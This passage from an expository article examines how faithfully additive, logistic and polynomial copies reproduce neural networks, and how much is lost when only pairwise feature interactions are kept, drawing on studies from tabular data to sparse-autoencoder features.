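The missing interactions account for much of the disagreement on bicycle rentals. Demand peaks at the morning and evening rush hours on working days, but around midday at weekends. A model that only adds one curve for the hour to another for the type of day cannot reproduce both patterns. When Tan and colleagues added pairwise interactions to the copy, its error fell from 0.98 to 0.60. The network also combined these two features with temperature, a three-way interaction that pairs alone cannot capture.

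Those two errors measure the copy against the actual rentals, not against the network, but they allow a rough estimate of fidelity. If the copy's departures from the network are unrelated to the network's own errors, the squares of the two add up to the square of the copy's error. The copy without pairs differed from the network by 0.92, and the network's own error was 0.38. Their squares sum to 0.99, close to the observed 0.98² = 0.96. The same calculation suggests that the copy with pairs differed from the network by about 0.46, half as much.

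Tan and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data from a known formula. When the formula had no interactions, the copies differed from the network by 0.07 to 0.08. When they added three interaction terms, the difference rose to 0.35, while the network's own error rose only from 0.14 to 0.21.

The copies absorbed part of these interactions into their curves. One of the added terms was |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|. Its average over x₃, which was spread evenly between −1 and 1, is 1/(2|x₄| + 1). This average falls from 1 at x₄ = 0 to 1/3 at x₄ = ±1, and the copy's curve for x₄ gained a matching peak at zero. The product x₁x₂ averages zero over x₁ for every value of x₂, so the curve for x₂ did not change, and an analyst who looked only at that curve would have seen no sign of the interaction.

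To check that the copies matched the network, Tan and colleagues added 1 to the number of rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then trained a new network and copied it. The copy's curve for humidity showed the bump. The copy was not trained on the altered labels, so the bump must have come from the network.

A simple network is easier to copy partly because it has learned less, so closer agreement does not always mean better predictions. Tan and colleagues also copied much smaller networks, with a single layer of eight units. On four of the five data sets, these copies matched their networks more closely than the copies of the large networks did, but predicted worse.

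Other ways of drawing a curve for each feature gave lower fidelity. On the telescope data, the error was 2.15 for averaged SHAP values and 3.17 for partial dependence, which averages the network's output with one feature set to the same value in every case. The distilled copy had an advantage because least squares directly minimizes the error that the test measures. In a later version of this work, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) also found that such methods represent the non-additive parts of a model in different ways.

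### Networks that have already seen the answers

Imitating TabPFN and similar pretrained networks requires an extra precaution, because their input includes the labelled cases, known as the context. If an analyst requests a prediction for a case already in the context, the network can copy that case's label.

*Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in a data set with five classes, the network typically divides its probability among two or three classes for a case outside the context. For a case inside the context, it puts more than 99.9 percent on the true class.

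If the network gives the correct class of a yes/no outcome a probability of about 99.9 percent in every case, the targets for the copy would be logits of roughly 6.9 for positive cases and −6.9 for negative ones. An additive model fitted to these targets would in effect be learning the labels. The analyst would believe that the coefficients described the network, when they were a poor version of those obtained by refitting the regression directly to the labels.

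The solution is to query the network "out of fold". Tanna and colleagues split the data into five parts with similar proportions of each class. They give the network four parts as context, record its predictions for the fifth, and repeat this until they have a prediction for every case. The context therefore never includes the label of the case being predicted. Using three or ten parts instead of five did not noticeably change the copies' AUC.

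Out-of-fold predictions come from five slightly different predictors, each with a fifth of the data missing from its context. To explain the predictor with the full context, an analyst should therefore measure fidelity on new cases, with all the labelled data in the context. Ordinary networks have a milder version of the same problem. Tan and colleagues found that as a network overfit a medical data set, its logits grew more extreme than the data justified.

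In *Pocket Foundation Models* and its companion study on health data, the copies of the network were three kinds of boosted trees and a small neural network. Logistic regression was only a baseline trained on the labels. Out-of-fold querying does not depend on the type of copy, so it should work for logistic regression too, but these experiments do not test that. The copies were trained to match both the network's outputs (70 percent of the weight) and the true labels (30 percent).

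The studies report "retention", the copy's AUC divided by the network's. In *Pocket Foundation Models*, boosted trees copied from the best network, TabICLv2, had an average AUC of 0.882 over 153 data sets and a retention of 96.5 percent. Retention can exceed 100 percent because it compares the two models' accuracy. It does not measure fidelity, which is also a limitation of DNN2LR's AUC results.

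Retention, the copied model's AUC as a percentage of the original's, can be a misleading measure of agreement. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) report an average AUC of 0.870 for TabPFN version 2.6 on 16 health data sets with yes/no outcomes. Boosted trees copied from it reached 0.862, a retention of 99.1 percent. The baseline logistic regression, trained without TabPFN, reached 0.857, which is 98.5 percent of TabPFN's AUC.

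### Multiplying out the weights

The NN2Poly method of Morala and colleagues gets translated coefficients by first using Taylor polynomials to turn the output of every first-layer unit into a polynomial in the features. Each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of these polynomials, which is itself a polynomial, and the method expands that unit's activation function in the same way. At the output, it adds up the coefficients for each combination of features.

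Morala and colleagues mostly use tanh, an S-shaped activation function with values between −1 and 1. Near zero, tanh(u) is approximately u − u³/3. Suppose a unit receives u = 0.2 + 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂. Multiplying out u³ gives x₁x₂ a coefficient of 6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the −u³/3 term adds −0.06x₁x₂ to the unit's output. Without the constant 0.2, this unit would produce no x₁x₂ term. A unit in the second layer can create further x₁x₂ terms by combining x₁ from one first-layer unit with x₂ from another.

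The number of terms grows quickly with the polynomial's order. For 54 features, a polynomial has 55 terms at order one, 1,540 at order two and 29,260 at order three. With third-order polynomials in four hidden layers, the final polynomial has order 3⁴ = 81. Morala and colleagues therefore drop every term above a chosen order, usually two or three, which works if the higher-order coefficients are small.

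The approximation becomes inaccurate when u is far from zero. At u = 1, the third-order polynomial gives 0.67, while tanh(1) is 0.76. At u = 2, the polynomial gives −0.67, while tanh(2) is 0.96, so the sign is wrong.

To prevent this, Morala and colleagues constrain the weights during training. They scale every feature to lie between −1 and 1 and require the absolute values of the weights into each hidden unit, including the constant, to add up to 1. The unit in the example satisfies this, since 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1, so its input u stays between −1 and 1. The outputs of tanh also lie in that range, so the same bound holds in every later layer. ReLU networks first need a smooth activation function in place of ReLU, because the method takes derivatives at zero, where ReLU is not differentiable.

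In one test, Morala and colleagues generated data from 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise and trained two networks, identical except for the constraint. The polynomial closely matched the constrained network's predictions but not the unconstrained network's. Over ten constrained networks, x₂x₃ and x₁, the two terms in the original formula, had the largest average coefficients. The constrained network learned more slowly, so an analyst who wants a polynomial that matches the network has to train longer and may end up with a weaker network.

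An extracted model can also agree well with a network that has learned little. If the network's output barely varies, almost any method can approximate it. In further simulations with other activation functions, sigmoid and softplus, Morala and colleagues found that the polynomials agreed well with the networks, and better as the number of layers grew, but the networks predicted the outcome poorly.

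In their largest real example, the network used 54 features to predict which of seven types of forest covered a patch of land in Colorado. It got 71.7 percent of the test cases right.

| Highest order in the polynomial | Label agreement with the network | Mean squared difference for spruce and fir, before conversion to probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.0501 |

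An agreement of 99.3 percent is high, since always answering with the network's most common label would give 51 percent. Because the first-order polynomial has no interactions, this agreement means that the network behaved almost like a linear classifier. The example shows that NN2Poly can translate a nearly linear network accurately, but it provides little evidence of whether the method recovers the interactions of a network that depends on them.

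Third-order terms made the agreement worse. Morala and colleagues explain that a higher-order Taylor polynomial can be accurate over a wider range, but its error grows faster outside that range. An analyst who adds terms to capture more interactions should therefore recheck the fidelity each time.

### A close copy that predicts badly

Eshbaugh measures how linear a network is by the R² between the network and its best linear copy, and calls this the linearity score. The score doesn't measure how well the network predicts. A network trained on y = x sin(x) plus noise, with x between −4 and 4, had an R² of 0.98 with the true values but a linearity score of about zero. The curve is symmetric about x = 0, so the straight line that fits it best is flat.

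The medical cost data gave the more surprising result. The linear copy was faithful to the network but predicted the true costs less well (R² of 0.67) than a linear model fitted directly to them (0.78). Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage to parts of its function that the copy cannot represent. This explains why the copy did worse than the network (0.87), but not why it did worse than the plain linear model, which cannot represent those parts either.

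Some algebra shows how odd this gap is. The true cost is the network's prediction plus an error. The least-squares fit to a sum is the sum of the separate fits, so

plain linear model = linear copy of the network + linear fit to the network's errors.

If the network's errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the inputs, the last part is zero and the copy is identical to the plain model. Otherwise, the gap in R² between the plain model and the copy equals the mean square of the last part divided by the variance of the true costs.

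Here the gap is 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11. The network's total squared error is 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 on the same scale. So about 85 percent of the network's squared error would have to come from a linear function of the inputs, and adding that function to the network's predictions would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. This is hard to believe, since a linear error is among the easiest for training to remove.

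The algebra assumes that both linear models are exact least-squares fits to the same cases and that all the scores are computed on those cases. A difference in the fitting procedure or the cases could therefore have produced some or all of the gap. A network that predicted too low for everyone would also add to the gap, because the copy would predict too low as well. Regressing the network's errors on the inputs would show how much of the gap came from the network. Until someone does this, the experiment is a poor guide to how much accuracy a copy normally loses.

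A similar rule holds for logistic regression fitted to the network's probabilities by maximum likelihood, the standard method. The imitated coefficients equal the refitted ones if the network's errors on the probability scale average zero and are uncorrelated with every term in the formula. In the earlier loan example, the network's error about borrowers with both features was correlated with ab, so the two coefficients differed.

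Eshbaugh's housing experiment tested the effect of a change in population. He trained the network only on homes in the middle 80 percent of the income range, then also tested it on the lowest and highest 10 percent. The table shows root mean squared errors against the true prices.

| Income range | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Linear copy's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
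| Middle 80% | About 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Highest 10% | About 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

At the top of the range, the network's error rose by almost 80 percent while fidelity stayed the same, so readers could not have told from fidelity that the network had become unreliable. At the bottom, fidelity fell by more than half, yet the copy's predictions were slightly better than in the middle. Eshbaugh concludes that the network behaves very nonlinearly for low-income homes. Part of the fall could also be because the network's predictions vary less there, as happened with the additive copy of the loan network.

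### Agreement around a single case

Some analysts want to explain a single prediction rather than the whole network, so they measure fidelity only on inputs close to that case. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) compare this local fidelity with another measure, relevance, and find that the two rank methods differently.

They convert every feature into yes/no statements coded 1 and −1, and explain a network's output f(x) for a case x with a short weighted sum, w·x. To create neighbours z of the case, they flip each statement at random, with a probability of 27 percent in the main tests. Outputs range from −1 to 1. The two measures are:

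fidelity error = average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over all neighbours

relevance error = average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over the neighbours with w·z = w·x

Relevance error covers only the neighbours that match the original case on every feature in the explanation. If the network outputs a label, relevance error is the share of these neighbours that the network labels differently from the original case. For example, suppose an explanation attributes a loan approval to high income and low debt. If the network rejects 2 percent of the neighbours that also have high income and low debt, the relevance error is 0.02.

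Koriche and colleagues tested neural networks on 16 data sets, with ten cases from each and five weights per explanation. Unlike LIME, their methods force the explanation to match the network exactly at the case being explained, so that w·x = f(x), which they call anchoring. LIME had a lower fidelity error than their exact solver on 14 of the 16 data sets but a higher relevance error on 15.

| Data set | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, exact solver | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, exact solver |
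|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Adult (income) | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.094 |
| Nomao (matching place records) | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
| California housing | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.017 |

On Nomao, LIME's explanations were closer to the network on average, but about 40 percent of the neighbours that counted as equivalent to the original case under those explanations received a different label. Sampling more neighbours did not help LIME. On the four data sets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, their methods had a lower relevance error with 100 neighbours than LIME had with 100,000.

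They attribute LIME's poor relevance to its lack of anchoring. LIME missed the network's output at the case in all 160 tests, and in seven of them by more than 1. But the lack of anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. Multiplying all of LIME's weights by a suitable constant would usually make it match the network's output at the case without changing which neighbours satisfy w·z = w·x, so the relevance error would stay the same. The difference in relevance between the methods must come from the features each selects and their relative weights, and anchoring can matter only by influencing those.

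A low relevance error is not evidence that the coefficients have the right size. Unless some weights happen to cancel, the error is computed over the neighbours that share the case's values on the selected features, whatever the weights are. It therefore tests whether the explanation has picked features that keep the prediction stable. Fidelity is the measure of how well the coefficients track the network's output near the case.

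These explanations contain no interaction terms. Koriche and colleagues suggest adding products of features. A product of two features coded 1 and −1 is also 1 or −1, so their methods could treat it as another feature. But their bound on relevance error would become looser, and their guarantees for the faster of their two methods would need new proofs because a product is not independent of the features that form it.

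## What is lost when only pairs of features are kept?

Many extracted models include only interactions between pairs of features, because larger groups are far more numerous and harder to plot. The network itself can learn interactions among larger groups. How much is lost by keeping only pairs depends on what the network has learned and on how the features vary together in the data.

### Splitting a function by order

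The functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance) writes any function as a constant plus main effects, pairwise effects and effects of higher order:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

When the features are independent, each piece is computed from averages of the output. The constant f₀ is the average output. The main effect fᵢ is the average output at a given value of xᵢ, minus f₀. The pairwise effect fᵢⱼ is the average output at given values of xᵢ and xⱼ, minus f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ, and higher orders follow the same pattern. Each piece therefore contains only what smaller groups of features cannot account for. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) explains that these pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f.

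The simplest case is a set of independent yes/no features, coded 1 and −1, with both values equally common. Each piece of f is then a coefficient times a product of features, and the variance of f is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. *A regularity lemma, and low-weight approximators, for low-degree polynomial threshold functions* (2009) states this rule, and *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) calls the part of the sum that comes from products of k features the function's "weight" at level k.

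The rule also gives the R² of the best pairwise model. Terms of order three and above are uncorrelated with every term a pairwise model can contain, so a pairwise model cannot reproduce any part of them. The best pairwise model therefore keeps the function's own coefficients up to order two, and its R² is the share of the function's variance in orders one and two.

The function f = 2s + st + stu has squared coefficients of 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6. Main effects alone give an R² of 4/6, or 0.67, and adding pairs raises it to 5/6, or 0.83. The three-way term accounts for the remaining 1/6.

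The loan model from earlier works the same way once its features are recoded from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, note that this coding produces the functional ANOVA pieces when all combinations of feature values are equally common. With a′ and b′ as the recoded features, the logit is −1.125 + 1.375a′ + 0.875b′ + 0.375a′b′. The main effects account for 95 percent of the logit's variance, which is why the additive copy of the loan network reached an R² of 0.95 without an interaction term.

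### When features move together

Now suppose u equals t in 90 percent of cases, while s remains independent of both. The product tu is 1 in those cases and −1 in the others, so it averages 0.8, and the three-way term stu behaves much like 0.8s. The best pairwise fit becomes 2.8s + st.

| Formula | R² when all inputs are independent | R² when u equals t in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2s | 0.67 | 0.78 |
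| 2s + st | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 2.8s | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 2.8s + st | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The R² of the best pairwise fit has risen from 0.83 to 0.96, although the function is the same. The three-way effect is now absorbed into the coefficient of s. Someone reading 2.8s + st would conclude that u has no influence, but switching u changes f by 2 in every case.

The errors are concentrated in the unusual tenth of the data where u and t differ. When u equals t, the function is 3s + st and the fit is off by only 0.2. When they differ, the function is s + st and the fit is off by 1.8, which on the logit scale is a factor of about six in the odds. The R² in these unusual cases is −0.62, so predicting their average would be better. If the fit is later applied to a population in which u and t are independent, its R² falls to 0.73, below the 0.83 that 2s + st would achieve there.

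Numerical features behave similarly. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, show that the product x₁x₂ is a pure interaction when the two features are uncorrelated and average zero, but that much of its variance moves into main effects when the features are correlated. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.5, the share that moves works out to 64 percent. The main effects that absorb this variance are parabolas, so a logistic regression with only straight-line main effects would absorb none of it.

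Correlation also complicates the decomposition. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) gives an example in which two normal features have correlation ρ. If f is x₁ + x₂, the averaging recipe produces main effects of (1 + ρ)x₁ and (1 + ρ)x₂ and an "interaction" of −ρx₁ − ρx₂, although f has no interaction. For dependent features, statisticians therefore use a different rule, which requires each piece to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. In the example with s, t and u, this rule gives 2.8s, st and a three-way remainder, s(tu − 0.8).

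Under this rule, pieces for different pairs can still be correlated, so their variances need not add up to the total variance, and "the share of order two" no longer has an exact meaning. The theory of Ferrere and colleagues also requires every combination of values to be possible. If u always equalled t, for example, the data could not distinguish stu from s.

### Conditions on three or more features

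Some functions consist entirely of interactions among more than two features. One example is the product stu, a three-way parity function that equals 1 if an even number of the three features are −1, and −1 otherwise. With independent inputs, all its main and pairwise effects are zero, so the best pairwise model has an R² of 0. The four-point difference for s and t is 4 when u is 1 and −4 when u is −1. A detector that averages these differences, as the Banzhaf index does, gives every pair a score of zero.

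Networks trained on tabular data may more often learn conditions such as "a, b and c are all present". If features are coded 0 and 1, this condition is the product abc, which pairwise terms can partly approximate. How closely they approximate it depends on how many features the condition includes and how common each one is. The table gives the R² of the best pairwise model when the features are independent.

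| Features in the condition | Each present in half of cases | Each present in a tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

Pairs of features approximate a three-way condition well when all three features are common, but poorly when they are rare. A categorical value such as "teacher" usually appears in a small share of a table's rows, so pairs are a poor substitute for a three-way cross of categorical fields.

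This loss rarely shows up in an overall fidelity figure. If each of three features is present in a tenth of cases, all three occur together in only one case in a thousand, so their three-way interaction adds little to the total variance. But in those cases, the best pairwise fit misses 73 percent of the interaction's effect.

### What a pair can lose on its way into the formula

A logistic regression can include the right pair of features and still lose their joint effect. A plain product of the two features can miss an interaction like x₅²x₆ entirely, as the artificial insurance data showed, but it approximates the interaction in a single ReLU unit much better. For max(0, x₁ + x₂), with x₁ and x₂ independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the term 0.6x₁x₂ captures 90 percent of the variance of the pairwise effect.

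*Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* warns that a curved effect of one feature can appear as a false interaction if the formula has no term for the curve. Suppose a network computes x₁², and x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. An analyst who fits a formula with x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ to the network's outputs will get a coefficient of 0.8 for the product, even though the network ignores x₂.

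Cutting numerical features into intervals, as DNN2LR does, avoids having to choose a shape, but it discards all variation within an interval. If two independent features are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and each is cut into k equal intervals, the grid retains (1 − 1/k²)² of the variance of their product. Two intervals per feature retain 56 percent and ten retain 98 percent, but a grid with ten intervals per feature has 100 cells, each of which needs enough cases for a reliable estimate.

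Binning can create interactions too. In *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization*, Thoresen (2019) studied outcomes that depend additively on x₁ and x₂, with no interaction. If the features are normally distributed and the analyst splits both at the same point, a false interaction appears unless the features are uncorrelated, the split is at the median, or their effects are equal and opposite. This happens because the split hides differences in x₁ within the "high" group. When the features are correlated, people in that group who are also high on x₂ tend to have different values of x₁ from those who aren't.

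The size of the false interaction depends heavily on how the features are distributed. In Thoresen's simulations with a correlation of 0.5 and splits at the 60th percentile, normally distributed features gave main effects of about 1.9 and an interaction of −0.16. Strongly skewed features, as incomes and insurance claims often are, gave main effects of about 2.8 and an interaction of 1.38, about half the size of the main effects.

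Thoresen also gives a real example, a logistic regression of deaths from heart attack among 132,150 Norwegians. With body mass index (BMI) and blood pressure as continuous features, their interaction had a coefficient of −0.01, which he considers practically insignificant. After he split BMI at 30 and systolic blood pressure at 140, the coefficient was −0.41. The odds ratio for obesity was then 2.25 among people with normal blood pressure and 1.49 among those with high blood pressure.

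The two coefficients are in different units, though, and the first, which applies to each unit of BMI and each 10 points of blood pressure, is less negligible than it looks. Thoresen's continuous model gives BMI a slope of 0.20 − 0.01 × (blood pressure/10), which is 0.07 at a blood pressure of 130 and 0.04 at 160. The coefficients are rounded, but on these figures the effect of BMI falls by almost half. Part of the interaction between the groups was therefore probably present before he made the splits, and the simulations are better evidence that binning can create an interaction.

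### Interactions found in networks trained on real data

Tsang and colleagues tested how many interactions real data sets require. They ranked interactions of any order with Neural Interaction Detection, then built an additive model with one small network for each feature and one for each top-ranked interaction. They added interactions until the additive model predicted validation cases as well as the full network did. On test cases, the full network had an advantage over a model without interactions, and the table shows the share of that advantage that the additive model recovered. The table leaves out any interaction that was part of a larger one.

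| Data set | Features | Interactions needed | Average order | Share of advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 2 | 2.0 | 99% |
| Bicycle rentals | 12 | 12 | 4.7 | 99% |
| Higgs boson detection | 30 | 11 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Letter recognition | 16 | 1 | 16 | 101% |

Two pairs were enough for the California data, and the stronger one was longitude and latitude. The letter data, where the task was to tell the letters A to M from N to Z using measurements of their shapes, gave a single interaction of all 16 features. No simple visual rule separates these two groups of letters.

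These orders may overstate how many features truly interact. The small network for a group of five features can fit a true five-way effect, but it can also fit any of the ten pairs within the group, so an average order of 4.7 doesn't mean that bicycle rentals depend on interactions of nearly five features. The detector also tends to merge linked pairs into one larger interaction, which may have raised the orders. For the letters, the 16-way term was in effect another unrestricted network, so the result doesn't show how well the 120 possible pairs alone would have done.

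Ferrere and colleagues measured how much of a network's output low-order effects can reproduce. Main effects and pairs together accounted for 91 percent of the variance in the network's outputs on bicycle data, 95 percent on data about electrical grid stability and 99 percent on the Pima diabetes data. On three other data sets, main effects alone accounted for 88 to 94 percent.

Some of the remaining variance belongs to main effects or pairs, because Ferrere and colleagues used a deliberately simple estimator, based on polynomials of limited degree, that can miss sharp changes in them. But the high figures are not proof that higher orders are unimportant, because correlation between features can make a three-way effect show up in lower-order terms, as it did with u and t.

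### Measuring orders with shallow trees

How much a network relies on high-order interactions also depends on how it was trained. Dropout, a common training technique, sets randomly chosen inputs or hidden units to zero at each step. If it removes each input with probability p, all the inputs in an interaction of order k survive with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is one half, a main effect survives half of the time, a pair a quarter of the time and a four-way interaction one time in 16. Lengerich and colleagues argue that dropout therefore slows the learning of high-order interactions more than low-order ones.

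To test this, they used distillation to measure the weight of each order of interaction in a trained network. They first fitted single-split boosted trees, which can represent only main effects, to the network's outputs. They then fitted trees of depth two to what was left over, then trees of depth three, and so on. A tree of depth k can combine at most k features, so the variance captured at each step estimates the weight of that order.

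The procedure was tested on networks trained to compute a product of one, two or three independent features, where all the variance should belong to a single order. With only 100 cases for the distillation, it exaggerated the high orders. The shallow trees had too little data to capture all of the low-order effects, so the deeper trees picked up the remainder, which the procedure then counted as interaction. The estimates improved with 1,000 cases and again with 10,000. An analyst who wants to measure interactions among more than two features should therefore increase the number of cases until the estimates settle. The extra cases require only realistic inputs and the network's outputs on them, not new labels.

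Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on 1,500 cases with 25 random features and a random outcome, so there was nothing to learn. The networks still learned interactions, including high-order ones, and dropout reduced them. Spurious interactions have many more chances to arise at high orders, since 25 features form 300 pairs but 12,650 groups of four.

The best dropout rate was lower when the data contained real interactions. One experiment added an artificial category to a text classification task, which applied only when k extra features were all above 0.5. The best dropout rate was 0.375 with one extra feature, 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. Keeping only pairs of features can therefore lose more from one network than from another trained on the same table with a different dropout rate.

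### Features inside language models

Some of the newest evidence concerns features inside a network instead of columns in a table. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether these features' effects on the model's behaviour also add together.

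For each prompt, the experiment removed random subsets of the 16 most active features and recorded how the model's output changed. Two formulas, one with only main effects and one that also included all 120 pairs, were fitted on 256 subsets and tested on 128 others. Each feature was removed independently with probability one half, which avoids the problem of correlated features and makes the variance rule for independent inputs exact.

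Adding pairs to the main-effects formula reduced how often it predicted the wrong direction of change in all 18 combinations of model and task, though sometimes only slightly. With Gemma-3 4B, the share of test subsets it got wrong fell from 12.8 to 5.1 percent on a task that involved completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, but only from 4.6 to 4.2 percent on a task about factual knowledge.

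The main effects alone explained most of the variance, typically leaving about 2 to 8 percent unexplained in the 18 combinations. A formula can evidently explain well over 90 percent of the variance and still predict the wrong direction for many changes, presumably because many of those changes are small.

Ma and colleagues also replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples, and the predictions were worse in all 18 combinations. Pairs were therefore the better choice for a fixed number of terms, but this comparison does not show how much all 560 possible triples together would add.

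Pairs missed more of the variance when the features came from an early layer, where more of the network's computation was still to come. For the name task at layer 9 of Gemma-3 4B, main effects typically left 23 percent of the variance unexplained, and pairs recovered a little over half of that. At the latest layer tested, main effects left 7 percent unexplained, and pairs recovered 84 percent of the remainder.

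In a harder test, Ma and colleagues steered the model Llama-3.1 8B by adding combinations of 16 feature directions and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. Main effects left 64 percent of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and adding pairs reduced this to 39 percent. In five of the 14 subjects, including law and mathematics, the pairwise formula predicted accuracy for new combinations less well than the main-effects formula did. The best pairwise formula can never be worse than the best main-effects one, so these failures must come from estimating 137 coefficients with limited data. Limited data may also account for some of the 39 percent.

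The order of an interaction also depends on how the features are defined. When Ma and colleagues replaced the learned features with random mixtures of them that spanned the same activity, the main effects explained less in every comparison. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the share they left unexplained rose from 2 to 12 percent. In tabular data, a three-way interaction likewise becomes pairwise if an analyst first combines two of the columns into a well-chosen feature.

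### Where pairs are enough

In practice, models that stop at pairs often predict about as well as full networks. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) compared additive models with different maximum orders on seven data sets. They trained a network, selected interactions from it with a version of Archipelago, and then used the original labels to fit a small network for each selected interaction. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) for the first five data sets and the AUC (higher is better) for the last two.

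| Data set | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to order five | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy use | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Release year of songs | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
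| Deaths in hospital (AUC) | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Higgs boson detection (AUC) | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

Keeping only pairs matched or beat the full network on four of the seven data sets and came close on California house prices. For appliance energy use, even adding pairs made predictions worse. The full network was clearly better only on the songs and the Higgs data, which are by far the largest data sets, with about 515,000 and 11 million cases.

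In Enouen and Liu's own comparison, a different pairwise model, built from decision trees that can be trained like a network, beat their order-five models on both data sets, with an error of 0.806 on the songs and an AUC of 0.811 on the Higgs data. Much of the gap between their order-five models and the full network must therefore have come from how they selected and fitted the interactions. This gives reason to doubt their inference that the two data sets contain important interactions of more than five features. The decision-tree model still did slightly worse than the full network, so higher-order interactions may still contribute something.

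Keeping only pairs may work well on smaller tables because, with a few thousand noisy cases, leaving out all the triples can remove more false effects than real ones. Lengerich and colleagues point out that the number of possible interactions grows quickly with their order while each one becomes harder to estimate, so a search through higher orders increasingly finds interactions that are due to chance.

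But this argument concerns accuracy, not fidelity, and it assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. In the example with s, t and u, pairs were nearly sufficient only while u and t stayed correlated.

Data can contain useful interactions among more than two features even when pairs are enough to match the network. On California house prices, two pairs had been enough to match Tsang and colleagues' network, but when Enouen and Liu extended the decision-tree model from pairs to triples, its error fell by 21 percent, from 0.222 to 0.175. The same extension cut the error on the wine data by only 5 percent.

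## What does an interaction coefficient say, and what does it not say?

Two analysts whose models make identical predictions can still disagree about whether two features interact, how strongly, and in which direction. They may measure effects on different scales, code the features differently, or divide one effect differently among correlated terms.

### Log odds or probability

In the simpler loan model, −3 + 2a + b, the interaction coefficient is zero. A missed payment alone raises the probability of default by 0.222, and a fall in income alone raises it by 0.072. Together they raise it by 0.453, which is 0.159 more than the sum of the separate changes. The excess comes from the S-shaped curve that turns logits into probabilities, which is steepest at a probability of 0.5. A fall in income moves a borrower closer to that point, so a missed payment then raises the probability by more.

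Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, made economists aware of this problem. (A probit model is like a logistic regression but uses the normal distribution's curve.) They define the interaction effect as a change in probability. For two continuous features in a logistic regression, it is the mixed second derivative of p:

b₁₂p(1 − p) + (b₁ + b₁₂x₂)(b₂ + b₁₂x₁)p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

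The first part is the interaction coefficient times the slope of the curve. The second part comes from the bend in the curve and is usually nonzero even when b₁₂ is zero. Its last factor, 1 − 2p, is positive when the probability p is below 0.5 and negative when p is above 0.5, so the interaction effect can have different signs for different people in the same data set.

For yes/no features, the corresponding measure is the four-point difference of the probabilities. The table shows it for the two loan models and for versions with a higher starting risk, as if a third feature had raised every borrower's logit.

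| Logit with neither feature | Four-point difference, no interaction term | Four-point difference, with 1.5ab |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.159 | 0.477 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 0 | −0.159 | −0.123 |

In the bottom row, the interaction coefficient is 1.5, yet the joint change in probability is smaller than the sum of the separate changes. Those borrowers are already likely to default if they have one of the features, so there is little room for the probability to rise further.

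*Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* reports that Ai and Norton found 72 articles with such interaction terms in 13 economics journals between 1980 and 2000. By their standard, none interpreted the coefficient correctly. The paper also warns that the usual significance test on b₁₂ does not test the interaction effect on the probability. According to *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, that test does show whether adding the term improves the model's fit.

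### In defence of the logit scale

Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, accepts the algebra but argues that the coefficient is often what a researcher wants. He calls an interaction "mechanical" if it comes only from the logistic curve, and "conceptual" if one feature actually changes another's influence. For example, someone who already loves a house will probably buy it, so a better investment value can hardly raise the probability of buying, even if the buyer weighs the two separately. The change in probability mixes both kinds of interaction, while the coefficient is meant to capture only the conceptual kind.

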